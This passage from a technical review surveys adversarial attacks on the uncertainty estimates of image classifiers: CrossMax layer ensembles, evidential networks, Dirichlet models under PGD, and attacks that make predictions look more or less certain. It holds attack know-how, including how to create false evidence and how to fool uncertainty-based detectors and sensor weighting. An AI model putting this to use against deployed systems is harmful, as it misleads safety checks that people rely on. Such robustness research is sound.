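Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an ensemble of ten networks with averaged logits was more robust than a single network at every perturbation size they tried, but its accuracy still fell to about 0% at 8/255. They then looked for disagreement inside a single network by attaching a simple classifier to each layer of a ResNet152 and attacking the final output. The classifiers on the early and middle layers mostly still predicted the original class, and the attacker's class became likely only in the last few layers.

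They suggest two uses for this. Disagreement between layers could serve as a warning that someone has altered the image, or the system could combine the layers' predictions and recover the right class. They pursued the second, which they describe as harder. Their rule for combining predictions, CrossMax, works on the logits in three steps:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that no layer dominates.
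2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score across the layers, so that no class wins through one extreme value.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the layers.

The network also received several noisy, lower-resolution copies of each image. An ensemble of three such networks reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

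The layers resisted because the attacks had targeted one of them at a time or had struggled with the gradient of CrossMax. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers while building the perturbation, then tested the result on the original defence. They used the official code to train their own networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 100 test images, with each row adding to the one above from PGD onwards:

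| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Built on a plain average of layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest drops on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with the average and from the final tuning. One perturbation can therefore mislead enough layers at once to change the combined answer, even though attacks on individual layers stay mostly local. An earlier version of the evaluation reported a stronger attack, but a bug had let its perturbations exceed the budget.

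Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy. Some layers may still have predicted the original class for the images that fooled the defence. If so, the simpler use of the layers' disagreement, as a warning signal, could have caught those images. An attacker who knew about the warning could add the disagreement to the objective, as He and colleagues did with the specialists.

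## Can an attacker create false evidence in an evidential network?

An attacker can make an evidential network output strong evidence for a wrong class. The network computes evidence from the pixels much as an ordinary network computes logits, so attacks on softmax confidence work on it with little change. In tests on CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations averaging about 2/255 per pixel value made the evidence no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

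### How far a raw output has to move

Suppose a three-class network outputs evidence of (2, 0, 0) for an input. The Dirichlet parameters are (3, 1, 1) and their sum S is 5, so the top probability and the vacuity are both 3/5, or 0.60. If an attacker raises the first class's evidence to 20, the parameters become (21, 1, 1). The top probability rises to 21/23, or 0.91, and the vacuity falls to 3/23, or 0.13. The prediction now looks well supported, although a cautious system would have sent the original to a human.

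How much effort this takes depends on the output function, which turns the last layer's raw outputs into non-negative evidence. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) compared ReLU with two other common functions and one of their own, which is exponential below zero and linear above. The table shows the raw output o at which each function gives the first class 2 or 20 units of evidence.

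| Output function | o for evidence 2 | o for evidence 20 | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: exp(o) | 0.69 | 3.00 | 2.3 |
| ReLU: max(0, o) | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Softplus: ln(1 + exp(o)) | 1.85 | 20 | 18.1 |
| Pandey and colleagues' function: o + 1 if o > 0, otherwise exp(o) | 1 | 19 | 18 |

With an exponential output, raising the raw output by ln 10, or 2.3, multiplies the evidence by ten regardless of the starting level. In a three-class softmax network whose other two logits are equal, raising the top logit by 1.9 increases its class's confidence from 0.60 to 0.91. Exponential evidence is therefore barely harder to fake than softmax confidence, measured by the required change in raw output.

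The figure of 18 does not make a ReLU network eight times as robust, however, because the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, not to raw outputs. A step of size ε moves a raw output by roughly ε‖∇o‖₁. A ReLU network needs raw outputs of 20 or more to express strong evidence on ordinary images, so its outputs probably also change faster as the pixels change.

An attacker can also inflate the evidence for every class at once. If a network computes evidence with an exponential, adding 2.3 to all its raw outputs multiplies the evidence by about ten, for example from (2, 1, 1) to (20, 10, 10). The predicted class stays the same and its probability rises only from 0.43 to 0.49, but the vacuity falls from 0.43 to 0.07. This attack doesn't work on a softmax network, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

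Engineers still have a good reason to choose the exponential function. On CIFAR-100, Pandey and colleagues measured an accuracy of 75.8% with it and 55.5% with ReLU. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the accuracies were 90.0% and 33.1%. They trace ReLU's lower accuracy to training images for which every raw output is negative. ReLU turns these outputs into zero, so a small change to the weights makes no difference and the network learns nothing from the image. When they trained on just four MNIST digits, a softmax network learned all four, but with a ReLU network two of the digits ended up with zero evidence and accuracy stayed at 50%.

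The same zeros can block an attacker. For an output function g, the gradient of the vacuity u with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓu = −(K/S²) Σₖ g′(oₖ) ∇ₓoₖ

With ReLU, g′(oₖ) is zero whenever oₖ is negative. An attack that follows this gradient stalls when the network finds no evidence for any class, which is how an ideal evidential network would respond to an unfamiliar image. The attacker can avoid this by raising one of the raw outputs directly until it is positive. A stalled attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, as it was for the Bayesian networks whose gradients Feng and colleagues found to be exactly zero.

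### What the training loss leaves open

Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. If the training set has many sixes with a similar circle, training reduces the evidence that the circle produces. If it has few, the network may keep producing evidence for 0 when shown a six. An attacker can exploit such a pattern because a perturbation can trigger it without making the image look like a 0.

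The loss also does not determine the scale of the evidence. The table shows what Sensoy and colleagues' formulas give for a training image in a three-class problem when all the evidence is for one class. The main loss is the squared error plus the variance, and the penalty is the term for wrong-class evidence at full weight.

| Evidence on one class | Main loss if the class is right | Main loss if it is wrong | Penalty if it is wrong |
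|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 1.76 | 3.58 |
| 200 | 0.0002 | 1.97 | 7.93 |

More evidence for the right class always lowers the loss, so training sets no upper limit on it. The main loss can never exceed 2, and raising the evidence for a wrong class from 20 units to 200 adds only 0.21 to it. The penalty adds another 4.35 for the same increase. It measures how far the Dirichlet distribution is from the flat one, which represents total ignorance, after the evidence for the true class has been left out. Without this penalty, training does little to discourage a network from assigning a great deal of evidence to a wrong class rather than a moderate amount.

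The penalty applies only to training images, but it may help indirectly on perturbed ones. If it stops the network from producing evidence in response to patterns that several classes share, an attacker has fewer patterns to exploit.

### High uncertainty after one step

In the original paper, Sensoy and colleagues used FGSM with perturbations of increasing size to attack small networks trained on MNIST and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. As accuracy fell, the evidential network's uncertainty rose, and it was very high for wrong answers. On MNIST, the dropout network was more accurate on the attacked images but remained overconfident. They concluded that their method improved on the state of the art in "endurance against adversarial perturbations".

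They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the expected probabilities, so that all the methods could use the same score, and did not report vacuity under attack. They also left deep ensembles out of this test. The ensembles had trained on adversarial examples, which would have given them an advantage, but without them the test does not show that evidential networks are safer than ensembles.

The more serious limitation is the use of FGSM, because dropout also looked good against that attack before PGD reversed the result. The ReLU output may have helped the evidential network here too. If a clean image has evidence of (20, 0, 0) and negative raw outputs for the second and third classes, a gradient computed through the ReLU contains only the first class's output. The FGSM step then lowers the evidence for the correct class without deliberately building any for a wrong one. The network can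 end up with little evidence for any class, and its uncertainty is high because the attack was incomplete. This explanation is uncertain, because Sensoy and colleagues do not specify whether the attack software worked from the evidence or from the raw outputs, and the problem would not arise with raw outputs.

### Four Dirichlet models under PGD

The broadest test of these attacks comes from Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. They compared four networks that output Dirichlet parameters but learn them in different ways:

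- **EvNet** is the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues, trained with the squared-error loss. The loss that Kopetzki and colleagues list for it has no penalty on wrong-class evidence.
- **PostNet** estimates how densely the training data fill the region of feature space around an input, and gives more evidence where they are dense.
- **PriorNet** trains on a second set of unfamiliar images as well, and learns to give them a flat Dirichlet distribution.
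- **DDNet** learns to reproduce the spread of predictions from an ensemble, here of five networks.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a VGG16 network, and every result is an average over five training runs. The perturbation budgets use the Euclidean norm. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3/255 if pixels range from 0 to 1.

They first tested whether certainty still indicates a correct answer when PGD attacks the label. They measured this with AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, with correct answers as the positive class. For a random ranking, this score equals the network's accuracy. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The last column is the score of a completely inverted ranking, calculated from the accuracy q as 1 + ((1 − q)/q) ln(1 − q).

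| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean AUC-PR | Accuracy at 0.5 (random AUC-PR) | AUC-PR at 0.5 | Inverted AUC-PR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvNet | 89.8 | 97.9 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| PostNet | 89.5 | 98.7 | 13.2 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| PriorNet | 88.2 | 92.9 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| DDNet | 86.1 | 97.6 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 11.0 |

Most of the evidential network's fall from 97.9 to 10.2 reflects the collapse in its accuracy. With only 11.5% of answers correct, a random ranking would score 11.5, so the evidence had become roughly useless but not inverted. PostNet and PriorNet did worse relative to a random ranking. PriorNet kept by far the highest accuracy, but its score was close to the minimum, so nearly all its wrong answers looked more certain than its right ones. At a radius of 0.2, the evidential network's evidence was still informative, scoring 57.2 against 48.8 for a random ranking.

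A second set of tests measured how well the scores separated attacked images from clean ones. With equal numbers of attacked and clean images, a random ranking scores about 50 and a completely inverted one about 31. On CIFAR-10, the evidential network scored between 48.4 and 42.5 as the radius grew from 0.1 to 4. PostNet reached 66.9 at a radius of 0.2 but fell to 31.2 at 4, where it was more certain about the attacked images than about almost all the clean ones.

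FGSM gave different results, which helps to reconcile these findings with the original claim. At a radius of 0.5, the evidential network's detection score was 63.3 under FGSM and 46.3 under PGD. At a radius of 4, the scores were 72.5 and 42.5. FGSM's one large step tends to raise the uncertainty, whereas PGD's many small steps can reach a wrong class without raising it. The comparison may mix two scores, because Kopetzki and colleagues print identical PGD figures for CIFAR-10 under differential entropy and precision. Precision is their name for S, so it ranks inputs in the opposite order to vacuity. Differential entropy measures how spread out the whole Dirichlet distribution is.

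On MNIST, the two scores clearly came apart. At a radius of 1, differential entropy detected attacks on the evidential network with a score of 75.9, while precision scored 42.7. This can happen when an attack moves evidence between classes without changing the total:

| Evidence | Vacuity | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 0, 0) | 0.13 | −4.27 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.13 | −3.03 |

Both rows have the same total evidence and therefore the same vacuity, but in the second row two classes have equal support. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "dissonance" for uncertainty from conflicting information, to distinguish it from vacuity. A system that checks only vacuity will miss an attack that replaces clear evidence with conflicting evidence. A stronger attack can also remove the conflict by continuing until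 nearly all the evidence supports the wrong class.

Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that none of the four models detects PGD label attacks with any uncertainty measure, but some of their own results show better detection. On MNIST at a radius of 0.5, the detection score was 97.1 using PriorNet's precision and 92.6 using PostNet's. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4, PostNet's mutual information reached 80.7, even though its precision ranked the attacked images as more certain than the clean ones. But these attacks targeted only the label, so an attacker who also targeted mutual information might avoid detection by that measure.

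### Attacks on the evidence itself

Kopetzki and colleagues then used PGD to change the differential entropy directly. They tested how well it separated CIFAR-10 images, the kind the networks were trained on, from the unfamiliar house numbers in SVHN. One version of the attack made the CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar, and the other made the house numbers look familiar. Only the second creates false evidence, since the first removes justified evidence.

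The evidential network's AUC-PR fell from 80.3 on clean images to 21.7 when they attacked the CIFAR-10 images and to 34.6 when they attacked the house numbers, both at a radius of 0.5. AUC-PR depends on the mix of images in the test, so the AUROC figures (in per cent, with 50 as chance) are easier to read:

| Model | Clean | CIFAR-10 attacked, 0.5 | SVHN attacked, 0.5 | SVHN attacked, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
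| EvNet | 88.0 | 24.6 | 47.9 | 24.0 |
| PostNet | 87.0 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 19.4 |
| PriorNet | 62.4 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| DDNet | 87.0 | 29.3 | 26.2 | 0.1 |

The evidential network was the most resistant of the four to false evidence on house numbers, but with an AUROC of 47.9, its score no longer separated the two sets. On MNIST it did worse than the others. When the attack made unfamiliar Japanese characters look like digits, its AUROC fell from 81.2 to 35.4 at a radius of 0.5, while PriorNet and DDNet stayed above 97.

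PriorNet was trained to give flat distributions to unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, but this helped little with house numbers, on which it scored 62.4 before the attack. After the attack, it ranked most house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

Two of the data sets contain tables of measurements instead of images. In one, Sensorless Drive, the network has to recognise a motor's condition from 49 measurements of its electric current. An attack with a radius of 0.1, which changes each measurement by about 1.4% of its range if spread evenly, cut the evidential network's accuracy from 99.0% to 35.3%. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar conditions fell from 74.2 to 21.4 when the attack targeted the familiar data and to 45.3 when it targeted the unfamiliar data. Without any attack, PriorNet and DDNet scored 28.1 and 21.0 on this detection task, which is worse than chance.

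On the same data, PostNet's AUROC under attacks on the unfamiliar inputs was 27.3 at a radius of 0.5 and 99.5 at a radius of 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that its density estimate explains such results, but the apparent recovery at the larger radius reflects a weakness of the attack, as with ACE at its larger budget.

The 2020 comparison covered only Dirichlet models, so it does not show whether an evidential network is easier to attack than a deep ensemble or a dropout network. DDNet is the closest of these models to an ensemble, but it is a single network that imitates the ensemble's members, so an attacker has to fool only that network. In the 2021 conference version, Kopetzki and colleagues again report that the models fail at all three tasks, and add that smoothing the outputs helped more than adversarial training.

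The missing penalty is a more serious concern. If they trained their evidential network without it, their results apply to a weaker version of the method than Sensoy and colleagues recommend.

### The wrong-class penalty and its price

To test the penalty's effect, Pandey and colleagues trained evidential networks with an exponential output on CIFAR-100, varied the strength of the penalty, and attacked the networks with FGSM. Without the penalty, accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger, but vacuity, which measures lack of evidence, stayed low. With a stronger penalty, vacuity rose with the attack's strength.

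This suggests that the penalty mattered to Sensoy and colleagues' result, although the two experiments differ in other ways. Pandey and colleagues used a logarithmic loss that Sensoy and colleagues had tried and rejected, partly because it produced excessively high evidence. The exponential output also always has a gradient for the wrong classes, so FGSM can create false evidence for them, which a ReLU may prevent.

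The penalty also matters when there is no attacker. One network restores damaged photographs of faces by choosing among 1,024 stored image codes. When it was trained without the penalty, the vacuity was extremely low for every choice, right or wrong. With a moderate penalty, accuracy was higher where the vacuity was lower.

But a strong penalty reduces accuracy, because it pushes training images towards zero evidence, where the network stops learning from them. At a strength of 1, the usual CIFAR-100 network was only 34.3% accurate. Its calibration error was just 1.6%, because it gave nearly uniform predictions for many images and so was rarely both confident and wrong.

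Pandey and colleagues' remedy adds a term that raises the raw output for the correct class whenever that output is negative:

−u · o_true

Here o_true is the raw output for the correct class. The vacuity u makes the push strongest for training images with no evidence. At the same penalty strength, the extra term kept accuracy at about 70%, but the network was badly underconfident, with a calibration error of 26.4%. The term makes a stronger penalty practical, but it does not directly limit the evidence on perturbed images.

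None of these FGSM attacks tried to lower the vacuity. High vacuity under FGSM shows that a network trained with the penalty can detect attacks that don't target it, which dropout could often do too. Running PGD against the vacuity of such a network would be more informative, but neither study did this, since Pandey and colleagues used FGSM and Kopetzki and colleagues tested a network trained without the penalty.

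Evidential scores are still popular as attack detectors. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes a detector that flips, blurs, compresses and otherwise alters each image, then measures how much the classifier's predictions and internal features change. A small evidential network uses five of these measurements to classify the image as clean or as one of five kinds of attack. The system reached an AUROC of 92.1% on Tiny-ImageNet.

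An attacker could still create false evidence under this design. Instead of evidence for a wrong object, it would be evidence that the image is clean, created by making the five measurements look ordinary. He et al. defeated feature squeezing, which also compares altered copies of an image. Boughdiri et al. assume an attacker with full access to the image classifier and list unfamiliar kinds of adaptive attack among the remaining risks.

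### Does evidence measure missing knowledge?

Critics of evidential learning also dispute what its scores mean on clean data. The training loss gives little reason to expect the uncertainty from a standard evidential network to shrink as data accumulate. Yet Gao and colleagues report that most current discussions treat this uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge and should shrink with more data.

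Suppose that ten training examples of the same input have seven labels for class A and three for class B. Counting them as evidence gives Dirichlet parameters of (8, 4) and a vacuity of 0.17. With a thousand examples in the same proportion, the parameters are (701, 301) and the vacuity is 0.002. An evidential network does not count examples in this way. Once its expected probabilities match the proportions, the average main loss is

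0.42 × (1 + 1/(S + 1))

in both cases, where 0.42 is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3. The loss keeps falling as S grows, so the best solution is unlimited evidence, whether the network has seen ten examples or a thousand. The penalty on wrong-class evidence stops this growth. But the main loss and the penalty are both sums over the training examples, so multiplying the number of examples by a hundred multiplies both by a hundred and leaves the best value of S where it was. The amount of evidence then depends on the strength of the penalty, which an engineer chooses. (In practice, the quantity of data can still matter indirectly, because one set of weights has to fit many different inputs.)

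*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) argues that existing evidential methods are essentially out-of-distribution detectors and share their pitfalls. It also argues that faithful uncertainty estimates seem to require modeling uncertainty about the network itself, which ensembles and dropout try to approximate.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) questions the method on similar grounds. It notes that many researchers consider evidential learning state of the art for tasks such as OOD detection and robustness to adversarial attacks. On adversarial robustness, it cites Kopetzki and colleagues, whose results mostly contradict that view.

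A defender of the method can reply that a score can rank predictions well without measuring knowledge. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the exponential network of Pandey and colleagues was right on 75.8% of all images, but on 99.2% of the 20% it was most confident about. Even their ReLU network, with an overall accuracy of 55.5%, reached 98.5% on its most confident 20%. Such a ranking is very useful for a system that only has to decide which clean inputs to send to a human.

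That reply doesn't hold for attacked inputs. The ranking works on clean images because those with few recognisable features tend to produce less evidence and more mistakes. An attacker can break that association by adding recognisable features. The evidential network in Kopetzki and colleagues' tests also ranked its clean predictions very well, with a score of 97.9, but this did not protect it against attacks at a radius of 0.5.

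Newer designs try to make the evidence more meaningful. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more general one that can represent several competing hypotheses about an input. The paper reports that epistemic uncertainty then falls as training data increase, which partly answers the critics. In its tests, the standard method confused ambiguous digits with unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while the new method separated the two.

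Yoon and Kim's network uses an exponential output and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If no raw output can change by more than L times the Euclidean length δ of a perturbation, an attacker can multiply the evidence for a class by at most exp(Lδ). Raising the evidence from 2 to 20, as in the first example, would require a perturbation of length at least 2.3/L. With L = 1, that is more than four times the radius of 0.5 that defeated the networks on CIFAR-10, but with L = 10 it is less than half that radius. Yoon and Kim use the normalisation to improve uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar and shifted data, and they don't list adversarial attacks among their tasks.

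## Is it cheaper to make a model look certain or uncertain?

Making a confident prediction look uncertain usually takes an attacker less effort than making it look even more confident. In one matched test on an image network, cutting confidence from 90% to 80% took about a quarter of the queries needed to push it up towards 100%. The difference shrinks when predictions start out less confident, and with adversarially trained networks, raising confidence is often easier than lowering it.

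The direction of an attack matters when a system weights its sensors by their uncertainty. Lowering the uncertainty score of a sensor that the attacker has already corrupted gives it more influence, while raising the score of a sound sensor gives that one less. Suppose a camera and a radar both have an uncertainty of 0.2 and the system weights each by the inverse of its score, so each has half the influence. An attacker can give the camera 80% of the influence either by cutting its score to 0.05 or by raising the radar's to 0.8.

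### Both directions on a small Bayesian network

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Pablo Arce, Roi Naveiro and David Ríos Insua attacked uncertainty in both directions and found raising it easier. They used two kinds of attack, which need only samples of the network's predictions:

- **Point attack:** minimise ‖E[g(x′, y)] − G\*‖², where g is any quantity the attacker cares about and G\* is the value the attacker wants it to have on average. To raise uncertainty, the attacker takes the average probability vector and aims for 1/K in every class.
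- **Distribution attack:** minimise KL(π_A ‖ π(y | x′)), where π is the network's predictive distribution, π_A is the one the attacker wants, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. The target is uniform to raise uncertainty, and puts everything on one class to lower it.

The attacker estimates the gradients from samples, which can introduce bias. The point attack's gradient is a product of two expectations, so the attacker avoids bias by estimating each from separate samples. The distribution attack's gradient contains a ratio of expectations, and a ratio of sample averages is a biased estimate of it. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua remove this bias by combining estimates from sample sizes chosen at random from a sequence in which each size is twice the one before.

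The network had two hidden layers of ten units each and was trained on MNIST using variational inference. The unfamiliar images came from notMNIST, which contains letters from A to J in the same format. The attacks raised the entropy of the network's predictions on the digits and lowered it on the letters. Each perturbation had a Euclidean norm of at most 0.5, which is about 4.6/255 per pixel when spread evenly over 784 pixels, if values run from 0 to 1.

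On clean images, the digits had low entropy and the letters had high entropy. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, raising the digits' entropy made the score nearly useless for telling the two sets apart. Lowering the letters' entropy was harder with both kinds of attack, but at 0.5 it also nearly eliminated the difference in entropy between the sets. In a balanced mix of digits and letters, accuracy on the lowest-entropy images also fell sharply, whatever share of the images the system kept.

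The two directions were tested on different images, which weakens the comparison. A network may respond more strongly to pixel changes in the digits it trained on than in letters it has never seen. The supplement also applies the point attack to a deep ensemble, treating its members as samples from a Bayesian posterior. The result appears only as a graph, with no statement of which direction was easier.

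### How entropy changes with the margin

With two classes, the effect of direction can be calculated. With p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) as the confidence at margin m, the slope of the entropy H follows from the chain rule:

dH/dp = −ln(p/(1 − p)) = −m,  dp/dm = p(1 − p),  so dH/dm = −m · p(1 − p)

The slope is zero at the decision boundary (m = 0) and approaches zero again for very confident predictions. It is steepest at a margin of about 1.54, where the confidence is 0.82. The table shows the effect of the same change in margin in each direction.

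| Margin | Entropy before | Entropy after | Difference | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 0.090 | 0.365 | +0.275 | up 4.1 times |
| 4 to 6 | 0.090 | 0.017 | −0.073 | down 5.2 times |
| 1 to 0 | 0.582 | 0.693 | +0.111 | up 1.2 times |
| 1 to 2 | 0.582 | 0.365 | −0.217 | down 1.6 times |

For the confident prediction, entropy rises by a larger amount than it falls, but it falls by a larger factor. A system that compares entropy with a fixed threshold is therefore easier to manipulate by raising entropy, while one that weights sensors by inverse entropy responds more to lowering it. For the uncertain prediction, the fall in entropy is larger both in amount and as a factor.

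The slope also affects how well an attack works. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓH = −m · p(1 − p) ∇ₓm

so an attack that takes steps in proportion to this gradient barely moves a very confident input. Signed steps ignore the size of the gradient, and the steps for raising and lowering entropy are then exact opposites. Even they fail once rounding turns the gradient into zero, as it did in some of the Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues re-tested. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens at a margin of about 17, where p becomes exactly 1.

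An attack on the raw margin avoids this problem because its gradient, ∇ₓm, lacks the vanishing factor. But an attacker who wants high uncertainty has to stop at the boundary, since uncertainty falls again on the other side. *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) describes an attack that increased a network's uncertainty and changed the label of a handwritten 6 to 4 at the fourth step. A second version of the attack then reversed direction, and the uncertainty fell while the label stayed at 4.

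With dropout or an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction has another drawback as an attack objective. Its gradient weights each output by pₘ(1 − pₘ), as does the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, so the confident outputs that the attacker has to move contribute almost nothing. Taking the sign of the gradient doesn't restore their weight. This may be one reason why Galil and El-Yaniv often damaged dropout entropy more with gradients from the plain softmax.

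The same reasoning fits a detail in the supplement to *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. The distribution attack beat the point attack on the digits, while the two did about equally well on the letters. With two classes, these are the slopes of the two objectives with respect to the margin, assuming that the point attack also lowers uncertainty by aiming at a single class:

| Goal | Point attack | Distribution attack |
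|---|---|---|
| Raise uncertainty | 4(p − ½) p(1 − p) | p − ½ |
| Lower uncertainty | −4p(1 − p)² | −(1 − p) |

For a digit with a confidence of 0.999, the slope for raising uncertainty is 0.002 for the point attack and 0.499 for the other attack, so the point attack makes little progress at first. For a letter at the boundary, the slope for lowering uncertainty is −0.5 for both attacks.

However, the vanishing slope cannot explain why raising uncertainty was easier. The model was confident about the digits, so the slope should have made them harder to attack. More likely, their entropy could change more, since a ten-class entropy near zero can rise by up to 2.3 nats. The difference between digits and letters may account for the rest of the gap.

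### The same images pushed both ways

Obadinma and colleagues removed that confound for softmax confidence. They picked test images on which a network's confidence was within one percentage point of 80% or 90%, then tried to raise and lower it by ten points without changing the label. The table gives the average number of queries per image. Caltech-101 is a set of object photographs in 101 categories.

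| Network and data | 90%, down | 90%, up | 80%, down | 80%, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 36.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 39.4 | 225.6 | 17.5 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 11.7 | 98.5 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 20.0 | 883.7 | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 264.7 | 700.7 | 149.5 | 323.9 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 31.0 | 235.3 | 16.1 | 140.1 |

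Lowering confidence was easier than raising it in all twelve comparisons. The margin, or difference between logits, explains part of this. With two classes, going from 80% to 70% confidence takes a margin change of 0.54, while going from 80% to 90% takes 0.81, or 1.5 times as much. On CIFAR-100, attacks on the ResNet-50 needed 1.5 times as many queries to raise confidence as to lower it.

By this calculation, the overconfidence attack is harder when it starts from 90% confidence. Falling to 80% takes a margin change of 0.81, while rising to 99% takes 2.40, about three times as much. The measured ratio was 4.3 for the same network and 44 for the transformer. A ten-point rise from 90% would require 100%, which a softmax can approach but never reach, so the attack on the transformer may often have run to its limit of 1,000 iterations.

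Query counts for unrestricted attacks can make overconfidence look easier to produce than underconfidence, because many images are already so close to full confidence that they need almost no change. On CIFAR-100, the full overconfidence attack on the ResNet-50 took 16 queries on average, against 74 for the underconfidence attack. The overconfidence attack's median was a single query, and average confidence rose only from 0.916 to 0.996.

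Keeping the label also makes the underconfidence attack more delicate. In the white-box version, Obadinma and colleagues randomly discarded part of each PGD update because strong updates tended to change the prediction. The best discard rate was 0.95 for the underconfidence attack and 0.2 for the overconfidence attack.

### When the attacker knows less

The tests with partial knowledge in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* concern regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. In the main example, a winery wants to raise its wine's predicted value from about 1.4 to 3, so it slightly misreports eleven chemical measurements to a rating agency that predicts the value with a Bayesian network.

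With an attack budget of 0.5, not knowing the network's architecture made almost no difference to the attacker. An attacker with a third of the training data typically missed the target by 0.73. One who knew only the seven most predictive measurements missed by 0.43, and one who knew only the seven least predictive missed by 1.36.

The goal of a second set of attacks was to double both the predicted mean and the standard deviation. Only the attacker with the seven least predictive measurements did much worse than a fully informed one. These attacks changed the prediction and its uncertainty together, so they don't show how hard it is to raise uncertainty alone.

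In a simpler test, an attacker tried to quadruple the variance of a linear model's prediction without changing its mean. The attacker knew neither the model's training data nor its prior assumptions, and the attack failed at every attack budget.

Even a fully informed attacker finds this hard, because regression has no decision boundary where uncertainty peaks. For the linear model, the predictive variance at input x is

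σ² + xᵀΛ⁻¹x

where σ² is the noise in the data and Λ grows with the number of training examples. The attacker can change only the second term. With 700 training examples, two independent inputs of unit variance and σ² = 1, quadrupling the variance means moving x about 46 units from the centre of the data. With ten examples it takes about 6. The classification result therefore doesn't carry over to a sensor that reports a distance or a speed with an error bar, unless its inputs are strongly correlated. With a correlation of about 0.98, a fully informed attack did increase the variance, though it also shifted the mean.

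### Larger networks and other scores

Many studies of uncertainty attacks cover only one direction. In 2023, Ledda and colleagues defined both overconfidence and underconfidence attacks but implemented only the overconfidence attack. Feng and colleagues only lowered entropy, and Gu and colleagues only lowered confidence.

A follow-up to the MNIST experiment suggests that raising entropy is harder on a better network. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) attacked a convolutional Bayesian network with a budget of 2, four times the earlier one. Maximising the entropy cut accuracy from 96% to 89%. The average of −ln p for the true class rose from 0.12 to 0.41, which means the typical probability of the true class fell only from 0.89 to 0.66. A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would score 2.30 on the same measure.

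That attack followed the slope of the entropy, which vanishes on digits the network classifies confidently, and this may have weakened it. Another result from Arce and colleagues shows that steps raising the entropy pull images back towards the decision boundary. Fifty PGD steps against the label left the network 6% accurate. When 25 steps against the label were followed by 25 that raised the entropy, accuracy was 53%, probably because many images crossed back into the right class.

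By contrast, the largest comparison of the two directions found that overconfidence attacks usually had the larger effect. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) attacked 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained, with 150 PGD steps in each direction, and measured the signed gap between accuracy and confidence. The overconfidence attack shifted this gap more in 18 of the 23 networks and the underconfidence attack in four, with one tie. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the overconfidence attack shifted the gap by 0.26 and the underconfidence attack by 0.14.

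Part of this may come from the measure. The underconfidence attack could change the predicted label, and whenever it made a correct prediction wrong, accuracy fell along with confidence, which hid some of the drop. The networks' initial confidence also matters. Adversarially trained networks tend to be underconfident, and with many classes the top probability can be below 0.5. The slope of the confidence p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5, so below that value raising the logit changes the confidence more than lowering it by the same amount.

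*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, an unfinished draft, also concludes that overconfidence is easier to cause, but its evidence is weaker. It compares an underconfidence attack that keeps the predicted label correct with a PGD attack that changes it. The PGD attack reached a gap of 0.85 between confidence and accuracy, largely by making the network's predictions wrong. The underconfidence attack had a target confidence of 0.25, so its gap would have been at most 0.75 even if it had worked perfectly.

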